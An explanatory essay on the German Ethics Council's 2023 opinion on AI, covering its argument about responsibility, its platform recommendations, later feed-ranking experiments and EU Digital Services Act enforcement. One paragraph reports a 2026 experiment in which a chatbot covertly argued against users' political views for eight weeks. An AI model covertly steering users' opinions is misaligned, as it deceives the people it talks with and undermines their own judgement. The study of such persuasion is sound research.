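# The German Ethics Council's 2023 recommendations on online public discourse and public administration

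## The Ethics Council and its test for handing tasks to machines

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent expert body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions, mainly in medicine and the life sciences. On 20 March 2023 it published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), an opinion on artificial intelligence in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Ten of its recommendations concern online platforms whose algorithms choose what people read. Nine concern public offices that use software to help make decisions about people, mostly in social services and policing. All of these recommendations rest on one argument about what happens when people hand a task to a machine.

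The Council is based on a statute of July 2007. *Macht und Bilder* (2024), a brochure for one of its public events, describes how it is set up. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints up to 26 members for four years, half on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the federal government's, and may reappoint each member once. Members come from the sciences, medicine, law, philosophy, theology and other fields, and none may sit in a parliament or government at federal or state level. The Council usually picks its own subjects, though the Bundestag or the government can commission an opinion. Its opinions are not legally binding on lawmakers, ministries or companies.

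In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council for an opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag already had two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital age. According to the Council's project page, *Humans and Machines*, the new opinion was meant to give the political debate a more fundamental grounding. This helps explain why the opinion, which includes advice on police software, opens with a hundred pages on technology, reason and action.

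The Council heard four technical experts in public on 25 February 2021; the transcript appeared as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021). Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning at Tübingen, explained that a learning algorithm searches a large space of mathematical functions for one that fits its training examples. She saw no intelligence in this and thought people ascribe it to machines whenever a machine surprises them. She asked the Council to concentrate on immediate problems, such as bias. One system trained on journalists' texts had completed "man is to surgeon as woman is to" with "nurse". The Council took up her warning about bias, but also discussed at length whether machines can be intelligent, a question she would have left aside.

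Alena Buyx chaired the Council at the time. Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at Hamburg, headed the working group, with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin as her deputy. Susanne Schreiber was one of the Council's three deputy chairs, according to both its announcement of the hearing, *Ethikrat hört Sachverständige zum Thema „Mensch und Maschine“ an* (2021), and its press release on publication, Deutscher Ethikrat (2023). She shares responsibility for the opinion as a member and officer of the Council, but is not documented as having led the writing. The press release names only Simon and Nida-Rümelin as heads of the working group, and Schreiber was not among the speakers at the launch.

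### From reason to responsibility

In the official English summary of *Humans and Machines* (2023), the German Ethics Council starts its argument by distinguishing theoretical reason, which aims at knowledge, from practical reason, which aims at a coherent and responsible way of acting over the long term. Software seems to share part of theoretical reason, since it processes information, draws inferences and follows rules. But the Council holds that software cannot judge, because it lacks understanding, intentions and any reference to a reality beyond language.

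Practical reason requires more. The Council lists eight abilities, including empathy and the abilities to weigh conflicting values, justify moral judgements, and control one's impulses enough to act on those judgements. It concedes that people fiercely dispute whether machines could simulate these abilities. But it holds that the abilities work together in a living body and a social world, so a machine that managed one or two of them would not have practical reason.

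After discussing reason, the Council turns to action, which in the narrow sense means doing something purposefully, intentionally and under one's own control. A falling roof tile changes the world without acting. Software changes the world far more flexibly, but it does not act either if it has no intentions. Human beings do act, and the Council calls this capacity authorship (Autorschaft), meaning a person's ability to act for their own reasons and to answer for what they do.

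The Council assigns responsibility only to those who can act. It treats responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, to whom, before which authority and under which norm. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, its managers are responsible for the refusal, to the applicant, before a court, under anti-discrimination law. If software worked out the refusal, the people who built it and put it to use are still responsible, because software cannot be. The practical danger is that there are many such people (designers, buyers, users, supervisors) and each can blame another, which the Council calls the diffusion of responsibility.

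### Whose authorship grows and whose shrinks

A machine that cannot act can still change what people are able to do. The Deutscher Ethikrat thinks people and technology continually shape each other. It rejects the simpler views that technology follows its own logic and society must adapt, or that people merely shape technology to their ends. So for every use of AI, it asks separately for each group involved whether handing over the task expands or diminishes people's authorship and their options for action.

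In the loan example, a credit score expands the bank clerk's authorship by giving them a broader factual basis and perhaps better reasons for a decision. The applicant's authorship shrinks, because they can neither inspect the score nor argue with it. It shrinks further if the score reproduces past prejudice. Von Luxburg told the hearing that such systems rate members of minorities as less creditworthy because of what the bank's past data contain. The clerk can also lose what they gained if they come to follow the score without thinking, because they are then reacting rather than deciding.

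Some losses happen without anyone choosing them. People come to depend on a system, which leaves them vulnerable when it fails, and they adapt their habits to its settings. Older ways of doing things disappear, for example when an ordinary activity comes to require a smartphone. The Council admits that such gradual shifts are hard to detect, and that there is little data to support the fear that software is slowly standardising how people think. This is a weakness in the test, because a loss of independence may become visible only after the old procedure has gone, whereas a benefit such as a faster decision is obvious at once.

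At the launch, Alena Buyx summed up the result by saying that AI must expand human flourishing, authorship and options, and must not diminish them (*Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, 2023). Read strictly, this would forbid a great deal, since Simon said at the same press conference that expansion for some can well mean diminishment for others. The opinion gives no method for weighing a clerk's gain against an applicant's loss. It names the strengthening of authorship as the goal and calls for particular attention to vulnerable and disadvantaged groups. This helps an official decide what to examine before buying a system, but not always whether to buy it.

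### Supporting a decision or replacing the person who makes it

The Council uses "replacement" for the end point of delegation, where a machine takes over the whole task. In decision support, the software supplies a forecast or recommendation and a person decides. Recruitment software can do either, by ranking applications for the personnel department to read or by discarding some before anyone in the department sees them.

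In its English press release, the German Ethics Council (2023) asks that machines support people rather than replace them, to prevent the diffusion of responsibility, and that humans keep effective control. Its general rule is that any technical process must end with a person who is able and obliged to take responsibility.

The Council wants a person at the end of the process to answer for the individual case. This demands more than that software not bear responsibility. The Council accepts that responsibility can lie with operators, so a fully automatic system would meet that weaker requirement as long as its operator answered for the results. Simon gave a reason for wanting a person there when she spoke after Buyx at the launch. Even if software puts the probability that someone will commit a crime at 99 per cent, nobody can know that the person in front of them is not the one in a hundred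 who won't. The forecast describes a group, so somebody still has to judge the individual.

The Deutscher Ethikrat argues that formally leaving a decision to a person does little to ensure that the person actually makes it. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them, a tendency known as automation bias. The Council suspects that people see data and calculation as objective and human judgement as subjective. Software that is formally limited to an advisory role can thus gradually come to determine decisions in practice, while the official merely signs them. Officials are also poorly placed to challenge a recommendation because they can seldom check the correlations behind it themselves.

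The Council considers two precautions, a warning notice on the system and a duty on professionals to give explicit reasons whenever they adopt the machine's proposal, for instance by pointing to their own experience or to a discussion with colleagues. The duty to give reasons seems much better, because a warning is easy to click away. Where an office demands reasons only from staff who depart from a score, agreeing with it is easier, whereas the Council's version would require some thought to agree as well. Giving reasons would also take time, and offices often buy such software to save time.

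Any handover of tasks must meet four further requirements. The people affected must learn how decisions about them are made. Somebody must settle in advance who is responsible and, where necessary, who is liable. It must be possible to understand whether the system serves its purpose. Those in charge must watch for gradual side effects, such as dependence, while they can still correct them.

### The functionalist objection

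Functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, is a serious challenge to the claim that machines cannot decide. It holds that what makes something a belief, a pain or an intention is its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. On this view, the same mental state could occur in a brain or in a computer, and a program whose inner states played the roles involved in weighing reasons and settling on an option would be deciding in the full sense.

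The Council replies with arguments from Thomas Nagel and John Searle. Nagel holds that being a conscious creature feels like something, and that even a complete description of functions leaves this out. We can study a bat's echolocation without ever learning what it is like for the bat. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering questions written in Chinese. In the Council's version, each question carries a number, and the person uses a table to find the matching answer. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. The Council concludes that only whoever drew up the table understood Chinese, not the person in the room or the room itself.

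Neither argument is decisive. Nagel's argument is about experience, and a functionalist can accept that a machine feels nothing and still hold that it compares options and picks one. Searle's critics have long replied that the whole system could understand even if the person inside it does not, which the Council denies without much argument. The Council's version of Searle's story also makes the task too easy, because it relies on a table of ready-made answers, while a machine-learning system can produce answers that nobody wrote down beforehand.

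The Council also argues that human reason depends on having a living body, and it infers from this a limit to how far AI can develop. This is a risky forecast about performance. In the same chapter, the Council grants that software will probably outdo people in more and more tasks.

It is unclear how firmly the Council holds the premise. When asked in effect whether future machines could act with full intention, Buyx's short answer to the press was "no". The Council is more guarded in its written text. It says that machines do not currently qualify as actors, and that they cannot act if one assumes they have no purposes. It defends the narrow definition partly on practical grounds, arguing that the word "actor" would otherwise apply to almost everything.

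The recommendations don't depend on the Council's strict view of machine agency. Two thinkers it discusses attribute more agency to machines than the Council does. The sociologist Werner Rammert accepts that technology can cause changes and could operate differently than it does, and reserves only intention for humans. The philosopher Luciano Floridi ascribes moral agency to systems that are interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Both still hold humans responsible, so a reader could agree with either and accept all the recommendations.

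Even a convinced functionalist could accept nearly all of the Council's position. An unfair score harms the applicant whether or not the system that produced it "decided" anything, and the software cannot pay damages or be dismissed. The insistence on a human at the end of the process would need a new defence if someone built a machine that could truly answer for its conduct. Citizens might still want a human there because they can vote out a government and take an official to court, but that argument concerns democracy and does not depend on what goes on inside the machine.

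### Generative AI since the opinion

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before the opinion. The Council mentions it in the introduction, and Nida-Rümelin said at the opinion's launch that it forces schools to ask which knowledge and skills pupils need, but the analysis mostly deals with earlier systems. Simon acknowledged this in June 2024, in her introduction to the online event on AI-generated images and political opinion for which the Council produced its brochure. She wrote that the working group had looked primarily at decision-support software, and that generative AI poses new problems on top of the familiar ones. People can use fabricated news to deceive others, and those who know that fakes are circulating may stop believing accurate reports.

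The test has to be stretched somewhat to cover a voter who falls for a forged video, because it concerns the effects of delegating a task and the voter has delegated nothing. But the voter loses a sound basis for their own reasons, which is part of authorship as the Council understands it. Lisa Herzog, a political philosopher at Groningen and a guest at the event, recalled the Council's call for rules on how platforms select content and personalise advertising. She argued that AI-generated content needs regulation too, especially where someone aims manipulated material at disadvantaged groups.

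## How platform algorithms shape public opinion

At a newspaper, editors choose what to print, and every reader gets the same edition. Social media platforms leave this work almost entirely to software, which selects and orders posts separately for each user. The German Ethics Council calls this algorithmic curation. It sees benefits for users, who quickly find what interests them, and for people whom traditional media ignore, who can reach a large audience. But the Council is concerned about the criteria the software applies, and it links advertising income, step by step, to the tone of political debate.

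### From advertising income to political tone

Most platforms make their money from advertising. Advertisers pay to reach people who might want their products, so a platform earns more if it knows its users' interests precisely and keeps them on the site for longer. It collects data on each user's background, contacts and habits, and a recommender system uses this profile to predict what will hold that person's attention. With the usual technique, collaborative filtering, if people with similar profiles lingered over a certain video, the system predicts that this user will too and places it near the top. It then uses the user's response to improve the next prediction.

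Posts that arouse strong feelings draw more reactions, so a system that favours reactions will spread them further. Here the Council cites Brady and colleagues (2017), who studied tweets on controversial topics in US politics. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet, such as "attack" or "blame", was associated with about 20 per cent more sharing. This figure describes what users chose to share. Ranking software could magnify that tendency, but the figure does not show how much any platform's software does so. The fifteen most effective words also included "care", "peace" and "safe", so moral-emotional language is not necessarily hostile.

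Facebook is the Council's main example. In 2006 its feed listed posts from a user's contacts in chronological order. After it introduced the "like" button in 2009, posts with many likes rose to the top, and over the following years the company added other signals, such as how long a user had spent on similar posts. In 2018 it gave more reach to posts that drew many shares, reactions and comments. Facebook said it wanted to encourage meaningful interactions and bring people closer together. Interactions rose quickly, but the posts that spread best were controversial ones that drew angry emojis or heated arguments.

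Political parties from several countries complained, according to an internal Facebook report, that their positive and factual posts had lost reach while attacks on opponents did well. The Council relies here on the "Facebook Files", a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* series based on material from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India gave similar accounts. Some of their staff thought the trend was bad for democracy but saw no way to avoid taking part. According to Haugen's material, Facebook's leadership, including Mark Zuckerberg, knew of the problem and rejected measures to ease it, citing business priorities.

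This is good evidence that people change what they say to suit a ranking formula, and in the Council's terms it means the parties lost some of their authorship too. But the 80 per cent figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that attacks its rivals has a motive to blame Facebook for the attacks. The case also provides no evidence of how the posts affected voters.

### The moderation dilemma

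The same ranking criteria also help hate speech and false news spread. Platforms try to contain both through content moderation, which means deleting posts, blocking them or limiting their reach under the law or their own rules. Usually a user reports a post or software flags it, and then a person or a program checks it against the rules. Human moderators, often in insecure jobs with outside contractors, may have only a few seconds to decide whether a post is satire or quotes an insult to criticise it. Software spares them from seeing killings and child abuse, but the Council found that it still often missed such context.

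If platforms remove too little, people who expect abuse stop posting, which the Council calls a chilling effect. Facebook employees put the success rate of the company's automated efforts against hate speech in the low single digits. Platforms can also suppress posts that break no rule (overblocking), and the law can encourage this. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force when the Council wrote, required platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Critics pointed out that a platform risked a penalty for leaving an illegal post up but none for deleting a legal one, so it was safer to delete when in doubt. Users who expect their posts to be deleted may then stop writing them, which is also a chilling effect.

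The Council thinks overblocking is plausible but hard to measure, because someone would have to interpret each deleted post in context. Chilling effects are even harder to measure, because there is no record of posts that people decided not to write. So nobody can say what level of deletion would silence the fewest people. Facebook and Twitter shut down Donald Trump's accounts after his supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and the Council asks whether a democracy should leave such decisions to private companies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice partly answered this in July 2021, when it ruled that platforms may remove lawful posts under their own rules but must respect users' fundamental rights when they apply them.

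### What the Council left open

The Council considered it fairly well established that platform content is becoming more emotionally charged. It was more cautious about filter bubbles, in which software gradually stops showing people anything that doesn't match their known preferences, and echo chambers, in which like-minded people confirm each other's opinions. The studies it cites had mixed results. One found that Facebook ranked news shared by friends lower when it clashed with the user's politics. Another found that Google hardly personalised its search results about parties before the 2017 German election.

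The Council was equally careful about microtargeting, in which campaigns use data about small groups or individuals to aim messages at them. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to infer people's personalities from Facebook data and tailor political messages to them. Nobody has clearly shown that this worked, and the Council suspects that the firm exaggerated to attract clients. In 2016 the firm also used a cruder method, showing an old clip of Hillary Clinton to Black Americans who were likely to vote Democratic to keep them from voting. The Council adds that merely knowing about such attempts can damage trust in politics. That is plausible, but it implies that exaggerated reports of manipulation can damage trust too.

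More recent evidence suggests that covert persuasion is difficult even for a capable AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom arose, and 40 per cent of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention the policy.

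Bots, programs that run fake accounts, produce a lot of traffic. In more than 240 million tweets about the 2020 US election, a few thousand bots set off as many bursts of activity as human users did, mostly by retweeting. But the volume of tweets is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds, and the Council accepts that the political effect of bots is disputed.

It also draws on Törnberg (2022) to explain polarisation without relying on filter bubbles. On this account, platforms constantly confront people with their opponents, whom they present as threatening or contemptible, and this conflict hardens people's positions. In the filter-bubble theory, isolation hardens them instead. The two theories call for different remedies, and later experiments offer a way to compare them.

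### Experiments on real feeds

If isolation drives polarisation, showing people less from their own side should reduce it. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested this and other changes during the 2020 US election and published their first results in 2023. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers separately demoted like-minded sources, cut reshared posts, removed political advertisements and restored a chronological feed. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The result for advertisements also counts against large effects from microtargeting, although an average can hide an effect on a small group.

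Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off may not reveal what it did while it was on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes, which matches the null results for Meta. But users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. They also began to follow conservative activists, whose posts followers continue to see after the algorithm is turned off. However, people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers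 couldn't measure.

Hostility between supporters of the two parties did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed contained. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, which fits the Council's claim that the software favours whatever draws reactions. News organisations accounted for about 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, where activists had a larger share. These findings support the Council's worry about the quality of information more than its worry about polarisation. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one. The software therefore slightly widened what they saw, which counts against the filter bubble, at least on X.

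Ranking can affect hostility when it targets hostile posts directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For a week, some participants saw hostile posts much lower in their feeds and others saw extra ones near the top, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

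*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with at least three years of change in American attitudes. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

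The extra hostile posts came from the participants' own political side, so these results support Törnberg's account less than they seem to. People felt colder towards their opponents after reading their allies' attacks, which could happen just as easily in an echo chamber. The experiment shows that hostile content affects how people feel about their opponents, but not whether they encounter it through isolation from the other side or confrontation with it.

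Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the Council's causal argument. The re-ranking also did not significantly change how much people used X or how often they liked or shared posts. Hostile posts may spread partly because they are political, and a platform could perhaps demote them without much harm to its business.

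Demotion seems to avoid only part of the moderation dilemma. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had led the team not to remove any posts. The group shown fewer hostile posts nevertheless saw about 91 per cent less of them than its control group. If a platform did this for all users, people could still publish hostile posts but would lose most of their audience for them.

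Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from a range of credible outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on news knowledge, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about 20 seconds a day on X.

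These effects are small, but the experiments changed only what a few thousand people saw, so political parties and others who post had no new reason to change their posts. The last step in the Council's argument, that politicians adapt to the ranking, therefore remains untested. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody.

### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

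The Council treats it as proven that YouTube's algorithms recommend more and more extreme content over time, citing Ribeiro and colleagues (2020). *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that Ribeiro's team tracked users' comments and found many users moving from right-wing contrarian channels to far-right ones. The comments show that these users moved, but they could have found the far-right channels without any recommendation.

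Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 automated accounts posing as viewers to isolate the algorithm's role. YouTube recommended congenial videos to partisan accounts, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology. As the accounts kept following recommendations, a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested the effect on viewers in experiments on YouTube and found that short-term exposure had only a limited effect on polarization. The Council's claim has therefore not held up as stated, although a narrower claim about problematic channels has some support.

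### Acting before the evidence is clear

The Council acknowledges that the evidence on filter bubbles and echo chambers is mixed, but it still wants society to counter them decisively because forming opinions is so basic to democracy. This position has some merit. Proof may take years, partly because researchers depend on platforms for data, and some of the harm may be hard to undo. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues strengthens the argument, since views that shifted when the algorithm was turned on might not shift back when it is turned off.

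Knowing how large a harm might be is not enough to choose a countermeasure. Belief in filter bubbles suggests showing people more from the other side, but Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments of this kind have both reduced and increased polarisation. The Council also makes its firmest call for action on one of the mechanisms it considers least certain. It would have had a stronger case with Facebook's 2018 change, where the company's own documents pointed to a problem.

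The more harm a measure could do if the diagnosis is wrong, the more evidence it should require. A platform can reverse a change to its ranking formula fairly easily, and the experiments on X suggest that such a change need not drive users away. A legal duty to delete more posts could silence people who have broken no rule, so it needs much stronger evidence.

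## The ten recommendations on platforms and what became of them

Most of the German Ethics Council's ten recommendations on platforms are meant to change how platforms collect data, sell advertising and rank posts, or to let outsiders see how they do so. None calls for more deletion. The EU had already passed the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, but most of it did not yet apply when the Council published its opinion. The Council saw the DSA as a start that did not go far enough. The DSA has since put several of the same ideas into practice, though nothing suggests that the Council influenced this.

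The strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people in the EU each month, a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services itself and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

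### Disclosure, outside checks and research access

In recommendation 1, the Council asks legislators to specify what platforms must disclose about how they curate and moderate content, and to have outsiders verify it. It considers voluntary reviews by company-appointed bodies insufficient. Under recommendation 2, inspectors should be able to see how a platform makes moderation decisions, which criteria it uses, and what part software and human moderators play. They should also learn enough about the ranking to detect systematic bias. Under recommendation 3, platforms could no longer turn away independent researchers simply by invoking trade secrets. Under recommendation 4, the amount and timing of disclosure should vary with the context, to protect privacy, security and intellectual property.

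These measures would provide evidence about every step linking advertising income to political tone, though they would not directly change anyone's feed. The public learned what Facebook's 2018 ranking change had done only through a whistleblower.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess every year the risks they create for society, such as risks to elections or free expression, and to reduce those risks. They must also pay outside auditors to check their compliance. The resulting reports are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI tool to search them.

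A company can also report a risk for years without reducing it much. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times on EU users' screens. The Commission noted in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding.

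A case against TikTok concerns the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, the Commission objected that users who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission objects to repetition, which is a narrower claim than the Council's that YouTube drifts towards extremes. Because the Commission's concern is mental health, the case may settle little about how feeds affect political debate.

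On moderation, the DSA partly meets recommendation 2. A platform must tell users why it restricted a post and whether it used software to decide, and send these explanations to a public database. But a standard explanation does not let an inspector work out how a moderator judged a particular joke or quotation.

The DSA also displaced Germany's Network Enforcement Act, whose 24-hour deadline critics had blamed for overblocking. The German Ethics Council mentioned in a footnote that the government was planning a new Digital Services Law (Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz). The law took effect in May 2024, repealed most of the old act and made the Federal Network Agency the national coordinator. Platforms must still deal promptly with reports of illegal content, but the general 24-hour rule no longer applies. Deleting a lawful post can now have legal consequences, because users can challenge the deletion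 through the platform's complaints system or an outside dispute body. How well this works depends on whether people can find the complaint form. In December 2026 Meta promised to make both reporting and complaining easier, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, for a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to research access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research, rejecting applicants because of their affiliation or location, or forbidding scraping (the automated collection of public pages) by contract.

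X then submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers public data free of charge, screen applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, in which national authorities advise the Commission, had found the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, so it is too early to say whether researchers will get what they need.

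Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority can also request non-public data. A platform may object that this would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of providing the data. This is close to what the Council wanted in recommendations 3 and 4. What counts as "data" is still open to dispute because the law never defines it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A researcher who wants to know whether moderators misread satire would need the posts themselves.

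Platforms are right, however, that sharing data with researchers can put users' privacy at risk. Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data came from an academic's personality quiz. The DSA therefore requires researchers who want non-public data to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

A more political objection is that governments could use such laws to control speech. The US government has criticised EU enforcement as censorship and threatened tariffs, as PPC Land reports. It will also join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The objection is weak in this case, because X can open its data and stop misleading users about accounts without deleting any posts. It is stronger against the duty to reduce risks. The Commission, a political body,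 judges whether companies have done enough about risks as vague as harm to civic debate, and a company that fears a fine might remove lawful posts.

### Advertising and the trade in data

Recommendations 5 and 6 address the business model at the start of the chain. The Council objects to the invasive way companies collect, analyse and sell data for advertising, not to advertising itself. It asks legislators to enable research into the connection between this business and algorithmic curation, to protect users' rights better, and to prevent the harmful effects of political microtargeting without stifling political debate. The Council thought a proposed EU regulation on political advertising addressed this last need but also showed how difficult such rules are to write.

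The regulation became law in 2024 and has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Online, advertisers may target people only with data those people have provided themselves, and only with their separate, explicit consent. They may not use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, for profiling. Google and Meta complained of legal uncertainty and stopped carrying political advertising in the EU.

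This ends political microtargeting through paid advertisements on their services, but also the transparent advertising that legislators meant to allow. New parties and small campaign groups lose a cheap way to reach strangers, while established politicians already have followers. Parties may also rely more on unpaid posts, whose reach depends on the ranking that the Council blamed for the angrier tone. Because the effect of microtargeting is still unproven, public debate has probably gained little from the change.

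For advertising in general, the DSA bans platforms from using sensitive data to profile people and target them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even where a platform could otherwise lawfully process such data. The DSA also requires large platforms to keep public archives of their advertisements. TikTok has promised to show each advertisement in full, including its links, and to update its archive faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

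The Council noted that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, addresses the power large platforms gain from data but not its effects on public debate. Under that law, the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between paying and agreeing to full personalisation. Meta later agreed to offer an option with less personalised advertising. The option gives users more control over their data, as recommendation 6 intends, but Meta still earns more the longer they stay on its platforms.

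### Duties of pluralism

Recommendation 7 concerns the power of a few companies over what a great many people see. The Council agreed that companies with a near-monopoly on how facts reach the public should have legal duties to protect pluralism and minorities and to prevent discrimination. Members disagreed about how far these duties should go, and only some wanted to extend the media-law rules on plurality, neutrality and objectivity to platforms' news functions where these resemble traditional media. In the full text, the Council presents a similar idea as one possible way out of the moderation dilemma. Facebook's newsfeed, for example, would come under broadcasting law, with legal rules for its curation.

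Existing law is less demanding. Since 2020 Germany's State Media Treaty, an agreement between the federal states, has prohibited influential platforms from systematically disadvantaging journalistic content without good reason. The DSA requires large platforms to assess the risk of harm to media pluralism. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has also generally required them to let recognised media outlets respond before restricting the outlets' content under the platform's own rules. None of these laws requires a feed to be neutral or objective.

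There are good reasons to stop there. A broadcaster has one schedule, which a supervisor can watch, whereas a platform builds each user a different feed from other people's posts. To enforce objectivity, an authority would have to decide what a balanced feed on immigration contains, and the state would come very close to judging opinions. Discrimination is easier to test for. News organisations' small share of X's algorithmic feed, for example, could be due to X disadvantaging them or to users reacting less to news, and a supervisor with access to the ranking system could find out which.

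### Choices and prompts for users

In recommendation 8, the Council asks platforms to offer their content without personalised curation and to give users more say over the ranking criteria. One option should show users positions that contradict their known preferences, and all options should be easy to find. The recommendation targets the step where software turns a user's profile into a feed.

The DSA covers only part of this. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, but they need not offer opposing views. A feed without profiling can still favour popular content. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so creators still have a reason to chase reactions.

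Platforms can also make a non-profiled feed inconvenient to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, in preliminary proceedings, to stop resetting Dutch users' choice of such a feed when they reopened the app. The EDPB wants platforms to present both options equally, without nudging people towards profiling, and to stop profiling users while the non-profiled feed is on.

Many people may not want such a feed even if it is easy to find. In the 2020 election research with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that people moved to a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less incivility on Facebook. The choice still matters for authorship, because it lets people decide for themselves what their feed is for. But if few people use a chronological feed, politicians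 have little reason to change how they write.

The evidence on showing people opposing views is mixed. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Americans to follow a Twitter bot that shared messages from the opposing political camp, and Republicans became more conservative. Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets with opposing political views, and those who received the offer became less hostile towards the opposing party. The Council proposes a voluntary option, which is closer to Levy's experiment, but the people who switch it on may be those who need it least.

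Recommendation 9 applies later, when a user is about to share something. Platforms should, for instance, ask whether the user has read the article or tell them how reputable its source is. Such prompts seem to have modest effects. Twitter reported in 2020 that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing one, though people who open an article may still misjudge it. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments in which a prompt made people think about accuracy, and found that it reduced their intention to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. That is useful for a measure that deletes nothing, although intentions in a survey may not match behaviour on a platform. Information about sources needs more care. X's checkmark once showed that Twitter had verified an account, and the Commission objected that anyone could now buy it.

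### A public European platform

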